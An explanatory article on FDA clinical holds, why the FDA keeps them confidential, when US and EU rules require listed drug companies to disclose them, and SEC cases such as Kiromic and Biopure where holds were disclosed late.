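# Public disclosure of clinical holds by listed drug companies and stock market reactions

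## What is a clinical hold, and why does the FDA not announce it?

A clinical hold is an order by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that stops or limits a trial of a drug in people. The FDA sends the order to the trial's sponsor, which is the company, university or individual researcher responsible for the trial. The FDA does not normally tell the public. When the sponsor is a publicly listed company, investors usually hear of the hold from the company, and the share price often falls sharply on the news.

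A sponsor may also pause a trial voluntarily, without an order from the FDA. Even after a drug gets through its trials, the FDA may decline to approve it in its present form by issuing a complete response letter. Neither is a clinical hold, though all three can reach investors as brief bad news about a drug.

### The thirty-day wait

A company ordinarily may not ship a new drug in the United States until the FDA has approved it for sale. A drug still being tested needs an exemption, which the sponsor gets by filing an investigational new drug application (IND). The IND consists mainly of a general research plan and the protocols for the first human studies, supported by results from animal toxicology tests.

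An investigational new drug application (IND) takes effect thirty days after the FDA receives it, or sooner if the FDA notifies the sponsor, unless the FDA orders a clinical hold. Once the IND is in effect, the sponsor may begin a first trial without the FDA's approval, except for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, which needs written permission. The FDA can order a hold to block or stop a trial, either in those first thirty days or at any time afterwards. Other comments that FDA staff make to a sponsor about a trial are "solely advisory" under the regulation.

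In September 2026 the FDA opened a pilot programme to bring drugs into human testing faster (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Sponsors would work with research institutions and file their applications in instalments. One aim was to reduce clinical holds, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*.

### What a hold stops, and on what grounds

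Section 312.42 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) defines a clinical hold as an FDA order "to delay a proposed clinical investigation or to suspend an ongoing investigation" (eCFR, *Investigational New Drug Application*). If the trial has not begun, nobody may receive the drug. If it is running, the sponsor may put no new patients on the drug, and patients already taking it should stop unless the FDA specifically lets them continue in the interest of their safety.

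FDA guidance from 2000 distinguishes complete holds from partial holds, which let some of the work continue. The usual example is a trial that may keep treating its current patients but may not enrol more. *Clinical Holds*, the law firm Goodwin's advice to drug companies, gives another. If the FDA is concerned about how the drug was made, a company with enough unaffected supply can argue for continuing with those batches.

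The grounds depend on the stage of testing. Phase 1 is the first use of a drug in people, generally 20 to 80 of them. The FDA may stop a phase 1 trial if it finds:

- an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury" to participants
- trial doctors who lack the training or experience for the study
- a misleading or materially incomplete investigator brochure, the document that informs those doctors about the drug
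- too little information in the IND to judge the risks
- in trials for life-threatening diseases, the exclusion of men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring.

Phase 2 and phase 3 trials are larger and test whether the drug works. The FDA may also object that one of these trials is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". It has more grounds for objecting to studies without proper controls, including a shortage of the drug or evidence that a rival treatment is better.

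None of the grounds on these lists requires that the drug has hurt anybody. *Responding to a Clinical Hold*, a National Institutes of Health guide for drug developers, cites FDA research showing that product quality problems are the most common reason for a hold, ahead of clinical and toxicology concerns. An impurity in a batch and a death in the trial can both lead to a clinical hold, so the term alone is a poor guide to how bad the news is.

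### From the telephone call to the lifting of the hold

Before imposing a hold, the FDA tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. Problems resolved at this stage never become holds.

If discussions with the drug's sponsor don't resolve the problem, the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug, or someone acting for the director, issues the hold order. They can do this by telephone. The order must identify the trials it covers and briefly explain why they are being stopped. The FDA must then send a full written explanation as soon as possible, and no more than 30 days after imposing the hold.

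Goodwin's lawyers wrote that many companies finish the first call with the FDA without knowing whether the hold is full or partial, and that the agency can take time to answer later questions. A listed company may have to decide what to tell investors in the weeks after the call, working from its notes of that one conversation.

To get the hold lifted, the sponsor must correct the deficiencies or otherwise satisfy the FDA that the trial can go on. This may take a change to the protocol, a new manufacturing step or more animal studies, and Section 312.42 sets no deadline for it. Once the sponsor has answered every issue in the order and asked in writing for the hold to end, the FDA has thirty calendar days to lift or keep the hold and give its reasons. Congress set that deadline by statute, as the FDA explained when it added the deadline to its regulations in 1998.

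Once a hold is in place, the sponsor may not resume the trial until the FDA gives permission, even if the FDA's reply is overdue. By contrast, a sponsor may start a first trial if thirty days pass without word from the FDA. If the FDA uses both of its thirty-day allowances in full, a hold adds two months to the time the sponsor needs for its own work. The sponsor can shorten this by starting on its reply before the written reasons arrive, which is one more reason to ask good questions on the first call.

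A sponsor that disagrees with the FDA's reasons may ask the agency to reconsider. If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year or more, the FDA may declare the IND inactive, and it may terminate the IND after five years of inactivity. An inactive IND remains confidential.

### Why the FDA stays silent

Under 21 CFR 312.130, the FDA will not disclose that an IND exists "unless it has previously been publicly disclosed or acknowledged". A hold is an order about an IND, so confirming the hold would also confirm the IND. Section 601.50, reproduced in FindLaw's *Confidentiality of data and information in an investigational new drug notice*, applies the same rule to biological products, which include vaccines and gene therapies.

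Sponsors mostly give up this first protection because they want patients, partners and investors to know what they are testing. The FDA has estimated that companies or third parties already disclose about 96% of novel drug and biologic filings (Studna, 2026, *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*).

For the contents of the file, section 312.130 borrows the rule for applications to sell a drug, section 314.430. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), that rule makes "no data or information" available to the public before approval, even when the application's existence is widely known. The FDA Commissioner may release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data when the public needs it to consider a specific pending issue, such as one before an open meeting of outside advisers. A letter explaining a hold is likely to be full of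 safety and effectiveness data. A company therefore does not make the file public by announcing its trial.

A more general rule, section 20.61, covers every record that companies submit to the FDA. It protects two kinds of material. A trade secret is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device used in making a product. Confidential commercial information is a broader category, covering "valuable data or information which is used in one's business" that its owner would customarily hold in strict confidence. The FDA therefore has to withhold business information that companies customarily keep confidential. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Evolving Complete Response Letter Disclosure Practices*, a law firm's commentary, treats a company's policy and practice of keeping a record confidential as enough to protect it.

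The Commissioner has a general power to release exempt records in the public interest, but according to the eCFR, this power does not cover material under section 20.61. Requests under the Freedom of Information Act can be slow. If the FDA thinks it may have to release a company's confidential records, it must try to notify the company, which gets ten working days to object. If the FDA overrules the objection, it waits five more working days, which gives the company time to go to court.

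Officials also face personal penalties for unauthorized disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act, reproduced in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Trade Secrets Act*, makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal, without legal authority, business secrets they learn through their work. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee loses their job. Section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, quoted in a Justice Department document, is a narrower prohibition covering methods and processes that qualify as trade secrets.

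The criminal law probably does not require all of the FDA's silence. Saying that the FDA has stopped a certain trial reveals no formula or process. It is easier to argue that this fact is confidential commercial information, since it is clearly valuable and a sponsor with no duty to announce it may well prefer not to. But section 312.130 settles most cases, and it is a regulation that the FDA wrote and can propose to change.

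The FDA has tried once to change this, in 2001, when it proposed to publish safety data, study protocols and other material from INDs for gene therapy and for transplants of animal tissue into people. BioCentury's *FDA proposes IND data disclosure* contrasted this with a policy of releasing "virtually no information about INDs". The FDA argued that these treatments could endanger people outside the trial, by spreading infections or by accidentally altering genes that patients pass on to their children, and that only public discussion could deal with such risks. It withdrew the proposal fifteen years later, as reported in FDAnews' *FDA Withdraws Rule Proposing Public Disclosure of IND Data from Gene Therapies* (2016). The FDA's more recent moves towards publication centre on complete response letters, but those releases appeared to have paused by November 2026, according to *FDA appears to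 pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

### Who learns of a hold anyway

A hold is hard to keep from the people running the trial, because the doctors who give the drug have to stop giving it or stop enrolling patients. Under section 312.66, those doctors must also promptly report all changes in the research, and any unanticipated problems involving risk, to an institutional review board, the ethics committee that approves and oversees research on people at a hospital or university. The NIH guide also lists trial sites, participants and business partners among those a sponsor should plan to inform. Partners often have a contractual right to know. In many cases, banks selling the company's new shares and a buyer examining its books have the same right, and they would be told under a confidentiality agreement.

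A large trial may run at dozens of hospitals, so many people can know about a hold that the FDA still will not confirm. Under section 20.81, information that a sponsor gives to trial doctors or ethics committees does not count as public if there are suitable safeguards for secrecy. A patient who has received the drug can ask the FDA for any IND safety report about its use in their own case, but that report need not reveal whether the FDA stopped the trial.

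The obvious public source is ClinicalTrials.gov, a trial registry run by the NIH, which has a status for suspended studies and a space for a short explanation. The sponsor or the researchers fill in both, so an entry can show that a trial has stopped without showing that the FDA stopped it. Many phase 1 trials need not appear there because the federal registration law does not cover them. Compliance is uneven even where the law applies. According to *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), the FDA contacted more than 2,200 companies and researchers in April 2026 about trial results missing from the registry. The FDA's concern there was missing results rather than missing notices of suspension, but the registry depends on the same people to report both.

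Securities law can also require listed companies to tell investors about a hold. A private company has no public shareholders and can inform its backers in confidence. A university or government agency running its own trial has no shareholders. The FDA's confidentiality rules protect these sponsors as well as listed companies, so a hold on one of their trials can begin and end without any public notice, though a listed partner may disclose it to its own investors.

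For most holds, the only public account is the sponsor's, if there is one. The sponsor chooses which of the FDA's reasons to repeat and how to word them. The FDA's letter giving those reasons is not public, so patients, reporters and shareholders cannot check the announcement against it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors, is better placed to check what sponsors say. Studna reported that under an agreement the two agencies signed in August 2026, the FDA may share nonpublic information that the SEC can use when it reviews company filings or investigates a company.

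## When must a listed company tell investors about a hold?

Under US securities law, a listed company must disclose a clinical hold when the hold is material and something also creates a duty to speak. A hold is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to trade. The duty to speak can arise from a quarterly report, a sale of new shares, or a remark by the chief executive that would mislead anyone who did not know about the hold. Otherwise, a company can often say nothing without breaking federal law, even when the FDA has just imposed the hold. Stock exchange rules are stricter, but shareholders generally cannot sue a company for breaking them.

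### What makes a hold material

The definition of a material fact comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), which concerned what shareholders should have been told before voting on a sale of their company's assets. The Court ruled that an omitted fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder's vote. Kulkarni and Graffeo quote this passage in *Reconciling FDA 'Radical Transparency' and SEC Disclosure Requirements*. The Court rejected a looser test, whether a shareholder *might* consider the fact important, because it feared that companies would bury shareholders in trivia. It also phrased the standard as whether the fact would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

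Basic v. Levinson (1988) extended the test to people buying and selling shares. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. Some lower courts had treated merger talks as immaterial until the two sides agreed on price and structure. The Supreme Court rejected that cut-off and told judges to weigh both the probability of the event and its magnitude for the company as a whole, so even a small chance of a very large event can be material.

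When a company applies this test to a clinical hold, the hold has already happened, so only its consequences are uncertain. For example, two invented companies, Solo and Legion, are testing the same drug, which investors value at $400 million. Solo has no other drug and $100 million in cash, so it is worth $500 million. Legion has fifty drugs and is worth $100 billion.

Suppose the FDA stops the trial because a patient has an unexplained liver injury. The hold has a 25% chance of ending the drug, which would wipe out the $400 million, and a 75% chance of causing a year's delay, which would cost $40 million. The expected loss is 0.25 × 400 + 0.75 × 40, or $130 million. Suppose instead that the FDA objects to missing records for one batch. This hold has a 2% chance of ending the drug and a 98% chance of causing a short delay that costs $4 million, so the expected loss is about $12 million.

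| | Solo (one drug) | Legion (fifty drugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $500 million | $100 billion |
| Expected loss, liver injury | 26% of value | 0.13% of value |
| Expected loss, batch records | 2.4% of value | 0.012% of value |
| Loss if the drug fails | 80% of value | 0.4% of value |

The liver hold is plainly material for Solo, and Legion has a good argument that neither hold is material for it. The batch-records hold at Solo is the difficult case. Its expected loss of 2.4% is below the 5% rule of thumb that accountants often use, but it also carries a 2% chance of losing most of the company's value. SEC staff warned in 1999 against relying on a percentage alone. Judges and juries do not do this arithmetic, and they usually decide after the news has come out, when they know how the share price reacted.

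Practising lawyers draw a similar contrast. In *FDA Pivots on Publishing Complete Response Letters*, an advice note from the law firm Skadden, Florence, Fox and colleagues wrote that a filing with the FDA is more likely to be material for a small company with few or no products on the market, while a large one may not mention it even in its annual report. But materiality does not depend only on the number of drugs. Legion's hold could be material if investors had bought its shares mainly for this drug, or if the liver injury pointed to a fault in a technology that many of its drugs share.

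Executives may also misjudge the probability. Kulkarni and Graffeo describe managers who believe in good faith that a hold rests on a misunderstanding, conclude that it is immaterial, and keep quiet to avoid alarming investors. Under Basic, their optimism lowers their estimate of the probability but not the magnitude. At Solo, the magnitude is so large that executives would need to be almost certain of a quick resolution to consider the hold immaterial. The NIH guide simply advises treating the hold as material non-public information and deciding whether to restrict trading by people who know of it.

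A company also cannot dismiss a hold because the medical evidence behind it is thin. In Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano (2011), shareholders sued the maker of Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of the company's sales. The company had kept forecasting strong growth after doctors told it that some users had lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not be material. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, noting that doctors and the FDA act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance. The Court added that the existence of adverse reports is not enough by itself, and that their source, content and context matter. A clinical hold is important context because it means the FDA took the problem seriously enough to stop a trial.

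### Why Form 8-K does not settle the question

A listed company files Form 8-K to report certain events between its periodic reports. The SEC says companies must file it promptly, in most cases within four business days of the event. That deadline applies only to a fixed list of events, such as signing a major contract outside the ordinary course of business, going bankrupt or replacing a director. *Securities Lawyer 101's Current Reports on Form 8-K* lists the items, and none of them specifically covers clinical holds. Florence and colleagues also note that the SEC has no disclosure rules specific to companies that the FDA regulates. The form's short deadline probably contributes to the belief that every hold needs an immediate announcement.

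Form 8-K does require companies to report one kind of government stop order. Under Item 1.04, which stems from a 2010 act of Congress, a company that operates a mine must report within four business days when federal inspectors order miners out because of an imminent danger. Congress has not passed a similar reporting requirement for holds on drug trials.

A hold can still indirectly require a company to file an 8-K. If a partner cancels a major licensing agreement because of the hold, Item 1.02 applies. If the company has to write down the value of an asset, Item 2.06 may apply. The four days run from that later event rather than the hold.

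Companies that choose to announce a hold on Form 8-K use one of two items. Item 8.01, "Other Events", is optional and is for news that the company considers important to shareholders and that no other item covers. Item 7.01 is for disclosures under Regulation FD, the rule against telling selected investors first. A report under Item 8.01 counts as "filed". If the company uses the SEC's short form for selling shares, the report automatically becomes part of the offering documents, which carry a stricter standard of liability. A report under Item 7.01 is only "furnished" and stays out of those documents unless the company says otherwise. The ban on securities fraud applies to both.

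### The exchanges ask for more

The rules of the two big US stock exchanges come closest to requiring companies to disclose a hold promptly. Nasdaq, where most small drug companies list, requires companies to promptly make public any material information that would reasonably be expected to affect the value of their shares or influence investors' decisions. Its guidance includes significant clinical trial developments as an example of news that may qualify. The New York Stock Exchange expects a listed company to "release quickly" any news that might materially affect the market for its shares.

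These rules cover only material news, so Legion could probably stay silent. Nasdaq also makes an exception in unusual circumstances, such as when a company can keep the matter confidential and immediate disclosure would harm its corporate objectives. If rumours or unusual trading suggest that the news has leaked, Nasdaq expects the company to announce it.

The larger weakness of exchanges' disclosure rules is enforcement. An exchange can halt trading, reprimand the company publicly or, in extreme cases, delist it. Delisting would hurt the shareholders the rules protect, and courts have generally refused to let shareholders sue over a breach. A company that ignores the rules but makes no misleading statement therefore runs a modest legal risk, though it may later lose investors' trust.

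### Quarterly and annual reports

A listed company that has not yet disclosed a material hold usually has to do so in its periodic reports. It files an annual report on Form 10-K and, for each of the first three quarters, a report on Form 10-Q. Neither form mentions clinical holds, but both require management to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect the company's finances. For a company with no sales, a hold mainly affects cash. If a trial takes a year longer, the company may run out of money before it has results.

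Larger companies must also describe their main risks in the annual report and update them in quarterly reports. The SEC exempts smaller companies, which would usually include one like Solo, from both duties, though many list their risks anyway. A common mistake is to warn that the FDA "could" place a trial on hold when it has already done so. Federal appeals courts have held that describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened can mislead investors.

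How long a company can wait to disclose a hold depends on when its next periodic report is due. The smallest listed companies have 45 days after a quarter ends to file a 10-Q and 90 days after the year ends to file a 10-K. If the FDA imposes a hold the day after such a company files its third-quarter report in mid-November, the next report is not due until the end of March, about four and a half months later.

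The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposes letting companies file one half-year report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of quarterly reports. This would lengthen the longest gap between periodic reports. A small company could file its half-year report in mid-August and no other periodic report until the end of March, about seven and a half months later. By late November 2026 the SEC had not adopted the proposal, and companies were still filing every quarter.

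In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, Atkins (2026) said that companies choosing how often to report might consider their other channels, including earnings calls and Form 8-K. For a clinical hold, these are weak substitutes for a quarterly report, because no Form 8-K item requires companies to disclose one and earnings calls are voluntary. Investor groups have objected more broadly that half-yearly reports would widen information gaps, according to Almazora (2026) in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*. The exchanges would also have to act, because the SEC proposal does not change their rules. Nasdaq currently requires companies to give shareholders quarterly financial information, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies*.

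The change might matter less for the smallest drug companies than these dates suggest. They spend cash quickly and often sell new shares, and selling shares carries its own duty to disclose.

### Selling shares while a trial is on hold

A company that sells shares to the public must register them with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. The registration statement must include the material facts that the rules require, and Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if it omits one. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

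Many listed companies register a large block of shares in advance and sell them in portions. They use a short registration form, Form S-3, which relies on their existing reports for most information but requires them to add any material change that those reports have not described. After the liver hold, Solo could not sell shares this way until it had told buyers about the hold.

Executives and directors also may not trade their company's shares on material information that the public lacks, so the company normally bars everyone who knows about the hold from trading. The enforcement cases below include the SEC's charges against Kiromic, which raised $40 million two weeks after the FDA told it of two holds.

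### Silence is usually lawful, and half-truths are not

Rule 10b-5 is the SEC's main rule against securities fraud. Part (b) prohibits false statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to keep a company's other statements from being misleading. It does not oblige a company to publish every important fact it knows. In Basic, the Supreme Court wrote that silence "absent a duty to disclose" is not misleading under the rule, and it treated "no comment" as generally equivalent to silence.

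In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a company's failure to disclose something required by another rule is not in itself fraud. Macquarie owned terminals that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil. A United Nations agency had adopted a cap on sulphur in shipping fuel, but Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. When it later announced a fall in contracted storage, its shares dropped 41%. Shareholders argued that it should have disclosed the cap in its reports as a known uncertainty.

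The Court distinguished pure omissions from half-truths, and Rule 10b-5(b) covers only half-truths. A pure omission occurs when a company says nothing on a subject, in circumstances that give its silence no special meaning. A half-truth occurs when it says something accurate but leaves out a fact that would change how investors understood it. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

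Shareholders therefore cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) merely because a company left a required fact out of a report. The SEC can still enforce its reporting rules, and Section 11 still covers omissions from registration statements. The Court did not decide whether other parts of Rule 10b-5 cover pure omissions.

Macquarie protects drug companies less than it might seem to, because a company like Solo has to say something about its only drug in its quarterly report. If the report says that the trial is enrolling patients, or repeats a forecast of results next summer, without mentioning the hold, that statement is a half-truth or false. Legion has less need to disclose a hold and may never mention the trial in its report, so its silence would be much closer to a pure omission.

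A hold can also raise questions about a company's earlier statements. Suppose Solo truthfully told investors in August that it was enrolling patients, and the FDA imposed the hold in September. Florence and colleagues caution that a company that has disclosed an FDA filing may have to keep investors informed of material developments. Courts disagree on whether companies have a general duty to update statements that were true when made. A forecast is more likely to need updating than a statement of past fact.

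Under Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, if an executive deliberately gives material non-public information to an analyst, a fund manager or a shareholder who is likely to trade on it, the company must publish it at the same time. After an accidental disclosure, the company must publish promptly, generally within 24 hours or before the next day's trading opens in New York, whichever is later. The rule does not apply to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential, so Solo may tell its bankers and partners about the hold under such an agreement, but it may not privately reassure an analyst who has made no such agreement.

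### The European rule

In the European Union, Article 17 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires a listed company to publish inside information that directly concerns it "as soon as possible", whether or not it has a report due. Inside information is precise, non-public information that would probably have a significant effect on the share price. A company may delay if immediate disclosure would probably harm its legitimate interests, the news does not contradict its latest public statements on the subject, and it can keep the matter secret. It must tell the regulator about the delay afterwards.

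An amendment that took effect on 5 June 2026 relaxed the duty to disclose for what EU law calls protracted processes, such as mergers or licence applications. Previously, a single step in such a process could be inside information that the company had to publish or formally delay publishing. Now the company need only announce the final event, but it must keep the intermediate steps confidential, and insiders still may not trade on them. Arthur Cox's *EU MAR Reforms* (2026) explains that the company must disclose if confidentiality is lost. The UK's separate version of the regulation also requires disclosure as soon as possible, but HSF Kramer's *Amendments to EU MAR* describes the change as one to the EU text.

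The new scheme does not clearly cover clinical holds. The European Commission's *Reglamento Delegado (UE) 2026/789 de la Comisión* (2026), the Spanish text of the regulation that supplies the details, lists 35 final events and does not mention clinical holds. Entry 22, on clinical trials, gives the conclusion of the trial as the final event. A company might argue that a hold is an intermediate step, which it could keep secret until the trial ended.

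The opposite reading looks stronger, because other entries require disclosure once a company receives official notice that an authority has refused or withdrawn an authorisation, even if the company can appeal. A hold on a first trial resembles a refusal, and a hold on a running trial resembles a temporary withdrawal. Annunziata (2026), in *Protracted Processes and the Timing of Disclosure After the Listing Act*, observes that every entry ties disclosure to a formal act, and argues that companies should apply the same method to events not on the list. An FDA order is a formal act. The regulation leaves the company to make that judgment, and to justify it if the regulator asks.

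A company that has published a timetable has even less room to delay disclosure. The regulation lists situations in which a company may not delay because the news contradicts what it has already told the public. One is learning that a product in development will miss announced results or deadlines, which is often the effect of a hold. A company that relied on the intermediate-step argument would also have to keep the hold secret at every hospital in the trial.

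### One hold, from telephone call to quarterly report

Solo's liver hold shows how the US rules combine, assuming that Solo is listed on Nasdaq, has a financial year ending in December, and has the longest filing deadlines.

| Date | What happens | May Solo stay silent? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August | Solo files its second-quarter report and says that it is enrolling patients. | There is no hold yet, and the statement is true. |
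| 1 September | The FDA telephones to impose the hold. | Under federal law, yes. No 8-K item applies. Nasdaq's rule already calls for prompt disclosure, and insiders must stop trading. |
| 3 September | An analyst asks how the trial is going. | "No comment" is lawful. "Enrolling well" is false. If an executive deliberately tells the analyst about the hold, Solo must tell everyone at the same time. |
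| 15 September | Solo wants to sell new shares. | No. It must disclose the hold or postpone the sale. |
| 1 October | The FDA's deadline for sending its written reasons arrives. | Federal law sets no new deadline, but Solo can no longer plead that it does not understand the problem. |
| 10 October | Rumours spread and the shares fall sharply. | Nasdaq can press for an announcement. Federal law generally does not make Solo answer rumours that it did not start. |
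| 14 November | The third-quarter report is due. | No. The hold is material, and any account of the trial that left it out would mislead. |

Solo could therefore wait about ten weeks to disclose the hold without breaking federal law, as long as it sold no shares and said nothing misleading. If the SEC had adopted half-yearly reporting and Solo had chosen it, the hold could have stayed out of its periodic reports until the end of March, seven months after the call.

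If Solo answered all the FDA's concerns by 5 October, the agency would have to reply by 4 November and might lift the hold. Solo would then have no current hold to disclose in its November report ten days later. But it would still have to consider whether the delay had changed its timetable or its need for cash, and whether investors would want to know that the FDA had stopped the trial over a liver injury.

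## What happened to companies that hid or delayed the news?

Kiromic BioPharma, a Houston company developing cell therapies for cancer, was in much the same position as the invented Solo. It had nothing on sale and only two drug candidates, and in June 2021 the FDA put both on hold. About two weeks later, Kiromic sold $40 million of new shares without telling the buyers about the holds.

### Kiromic: 58 days

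The fullest account is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Kiromic BioPharma, Inc* (2024), which Kiromic accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

In May 2021 Kiromic announced that it had filed INDs for both candidates, expected the FDA's response within thirty days and would start trials in the third quarter. On 16 June the FDA phoned Kiromic's chief medical officer to put the first IND on hold. In an email that day the FDA called one section of the filing "grossly deficient" and said it could not assess the product's risk without more information, including on manufacturing and testing. The medical officer forwarded the email to the chief executive, Maurizio Chiriva-Internati.

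The FDA imposed the second hold by telephone on 17 June. The medical officer recommended disclosing both holds promptly, and Chiriva-Internati agreed. But that same day the two top executives joined a call with outside advisers on the share sale. The chief financial officer, Tony Tontat, told the advisers that Kiromic was still waiting for the FDA's authorization, and Chiriva-Internati did not correct him.

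The board met on 22 June. Chiriva-Internati, who is not a native English speaker, told the directors that the FDA wanted thirty more days for a second review and that the applications were administratively on hold. Some directors took this to mean that the FDA had not yet decided.

By then Kiromic had only a few months' cash left. Its 30 June prospectus described what would happen "if the FDA imposes a clinical hold", although the FDA had imposed two about two weeks earlier. On 28 and 29 June its executives held at least ten calls with potential investors. On one, Tontat said that a reply from the FDA normally took 30 to 60 days and that Kiromic was very confident of getting permission. Chiriva-Internati was on the call and said nothing. He had not passed on the FDA's email, so Tontat may have believed what he told the investors.

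A listener who knew the FDA's thirty-day rule could have spotted the problem. Tontat said Kiromic had filed the INDs on 24 May, 36 days earlier, so either Kiromic could already start its trials or the FDA had stopped them. The underwriters, the banks selling the shares, considered the trial timetable the most important part of the offering, yet they seem to have missed this.

Kiromic raised the $40 million on 2 July. The FDA's written reasons arrived on 13 July, and the next day Tontat urged prompt disclosure. The board approved a press release, which Kiromic published on 16 July. It said that the FDA had "returned with comments" and that Kiromic still expected to start trials on time, but it did not use the words "clinical hold". The SEC calculated that the shares had an abnormal fall of 16.36%, a loss of about $9.7 million. This implies that the company had been worth about $59 million,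 two weeks after it raised $40 million.

On 13 August Kiromic filed a quarterly report that omitted the holds and postponed the first dosing to early 2022. In a separate press release that day, it said it had asked to meet the FDA about "the clinical hold issues". This was its first public mention of a hold, 58 days after the first telephone call. The company did not disclose in the release that the holds predated the share sale.

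After the quarterly report, Kiromic's anonymous staff hotline received two complaints about the company's disclosures. Independent directors hired outside lawyers, who confirmed that Kiromic had known of the holds before the sale. The company dismissed Chiriva-Internati, publicly admitted that it had disclosed the holds late, and reported itself to the SEC.

The SEC settled its case against Kiromic in December 2024 and did not fine the company, citing its self-report, remedial steps and cooperation. Chiriva-Internati agreed to pay $125,000 and not to serve as an officer or director of a public company for three years (SEC, 2024). Tontat, who had certified the quarterly report, agreed to pay $20,000 (Arnold & Porter, *Recent SEC Case Against Biotech Company Highlights the Intersection Between FDA Findings*, 2024). The SEC charged Kiromic with fraud under provisions that cover carelessness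 as well as intent, so the order does not establish that the company intended to deceive anyone.

### Biopure: eight months

Biopure, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had been developing its main product, a blood substitute called Hemopure made from cow's haemoglobin, since 1984. In 2003 it had an application before the FDA to sell Hemopure for surgical patients, and in March it filed an IND to test the product on trauma victims. The table is based on the SEC's 2005 complaint, whose allegations Biopure neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

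| Date in 2003 | What the FDA did | What Biopure told investors |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Put the trauma trial on hold for safety reasons | Nothing about the hold. It sold shares on 16 April, 2 May and 6 May |
| 22 May | | It was preparing for a trauma trial in hospitals |
| 30 May | Refused to lift the hold, and took 90 more days to review the surgery application | The extension was a very positive development |
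| 30 July to 1 August | Refused again, and sent a complete response letter on the surgery application | The FDA had asked for additional information. The shares rose 22% |
| 12 to 15 September | | A prospectus correctly named the complete response letter. The shares fell 6.5%, and Biopure blamed a "junior lawyer" and removed the phrase |
| 11 December | | It had received a complete response letter |
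| 24 December | | The trauma trial was on hold |

Biopure argued that it did not have to disclose a hold on a proposed trial for a new use, according to BioCentury's *Biopure hematology news*. The argument has some merit, because silence alone is usually lawful. But Biopure had told shareholders in February that trauma was its first clinical priority, and it kept discussing trauma trials after the FDA had barred them. It also stated in offering documents that surgery was the only use for which it had applied.

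The hold was also relevant to the surgery application, which mattered far more to Biopure's value. The FDA had imposed the hold because patients given Hemopure in the main surgery trial had more life-threatening events than patients given blood. Investors who knew this in April would have had more than three months' warning of the July letter, which listed over 220 deficiencies and questions. On the 30 May call, an analyst asked whether the extra analyses behind the extension concerned safety, statistics or patient records. Biopure had submitted them to get the hold lifted, but the chief executive, Thomas Moore, declined to be much more specific.

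On 23 July Biopure received $16.1 million for 3,083,000 shares, or about $5.23 each. By 29 December the price was $2.33. The hold explains only part of that decline, because investors had also learned of the complete response letter and a long delay in answering it. The 14% fall on the first trading day after Christmas has two possible causes, because Biopure's Christmas Eve release disclosed both the hold and SEC staff's plan to recommend legal action against the company.

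Biopure raised more than $35 million during the period, according to the SEC (2006). To settle, it accepted a court order against future violations and had to hire a consultant to review its disclosure policies. The SEC did not announce a fine against the company. The general counsel, Jane Kober, paid $40,000, and Rausch, a former executive, settled with the SEC for the same amount. Moore's penalty was $120,000, according to the SEC's *Litigation Release No. 20010* (2007).

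### Advaxis: five days

A shorter delay is harder to judge. On Thursday 1 October 2015 the FDA told Advaxis, a cancer immunotherapy company in New Jersey, that its drug axalimogene filolisbac was on hold in four trials. Advaxis (2015) announced the hold the following Tuesday and predicted that it would be resolved quickly. The shares fell 25.8% in after-hours trading, according to Citeline's *Advaxis Sinks On Delayed Disclosure Of Clinical Hold*.

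Anyone who bought Advaxis shares in the three full trading days after the FDA's notice paid a price that did not reflect the hold. There is no public sign that insiders sold during that time, and the SEC does not appear to have brought a case. No federal deadline applied, though Nasdaq's rule calls for prompt disclosure. A five-day delay is long for a company that already has the FDA's reasons, but it is easier to defend if managers were still finding out what the hold covered.

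The hold followed the death of a patient with cervical cancer. Reuters' *FDA puts clinical hold on Advaxis cancer drug* (2015) reported that Advaxis attributed her death to the cancer and said its drug had played no part. She had tested positive for *Listeria*, the bacterium on which Advaxis based its therapies, more than two years after her last dose. BioCentury's *ADXS-HER2* (2015) reported that the FDA agreed the cancer had killed her. But by early November the agency had extended the hold to two more Advaxis products, so the company's October assurance that the hold affected only one drug was out of date.

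### Rocket: a lawsuit without a ruling

Shareholders can also sue without waiting for the SEC, usually through a class action, in which a few investors represent everyone who bought shares during a given period. Rocket Pharmaceuticals faces one in New Jersey. On 27 May 2025 it disclosed that the FDA had put its main trial of RP-A501 on hold after a patient died. RP-A501 is a gene therapy for Danon disease, a rare inherited heart condition. The shares fell 62.8% to $2.33, according to *Rocket Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, a page by Glancy Prongay & Murray, a law firm that represents investors.

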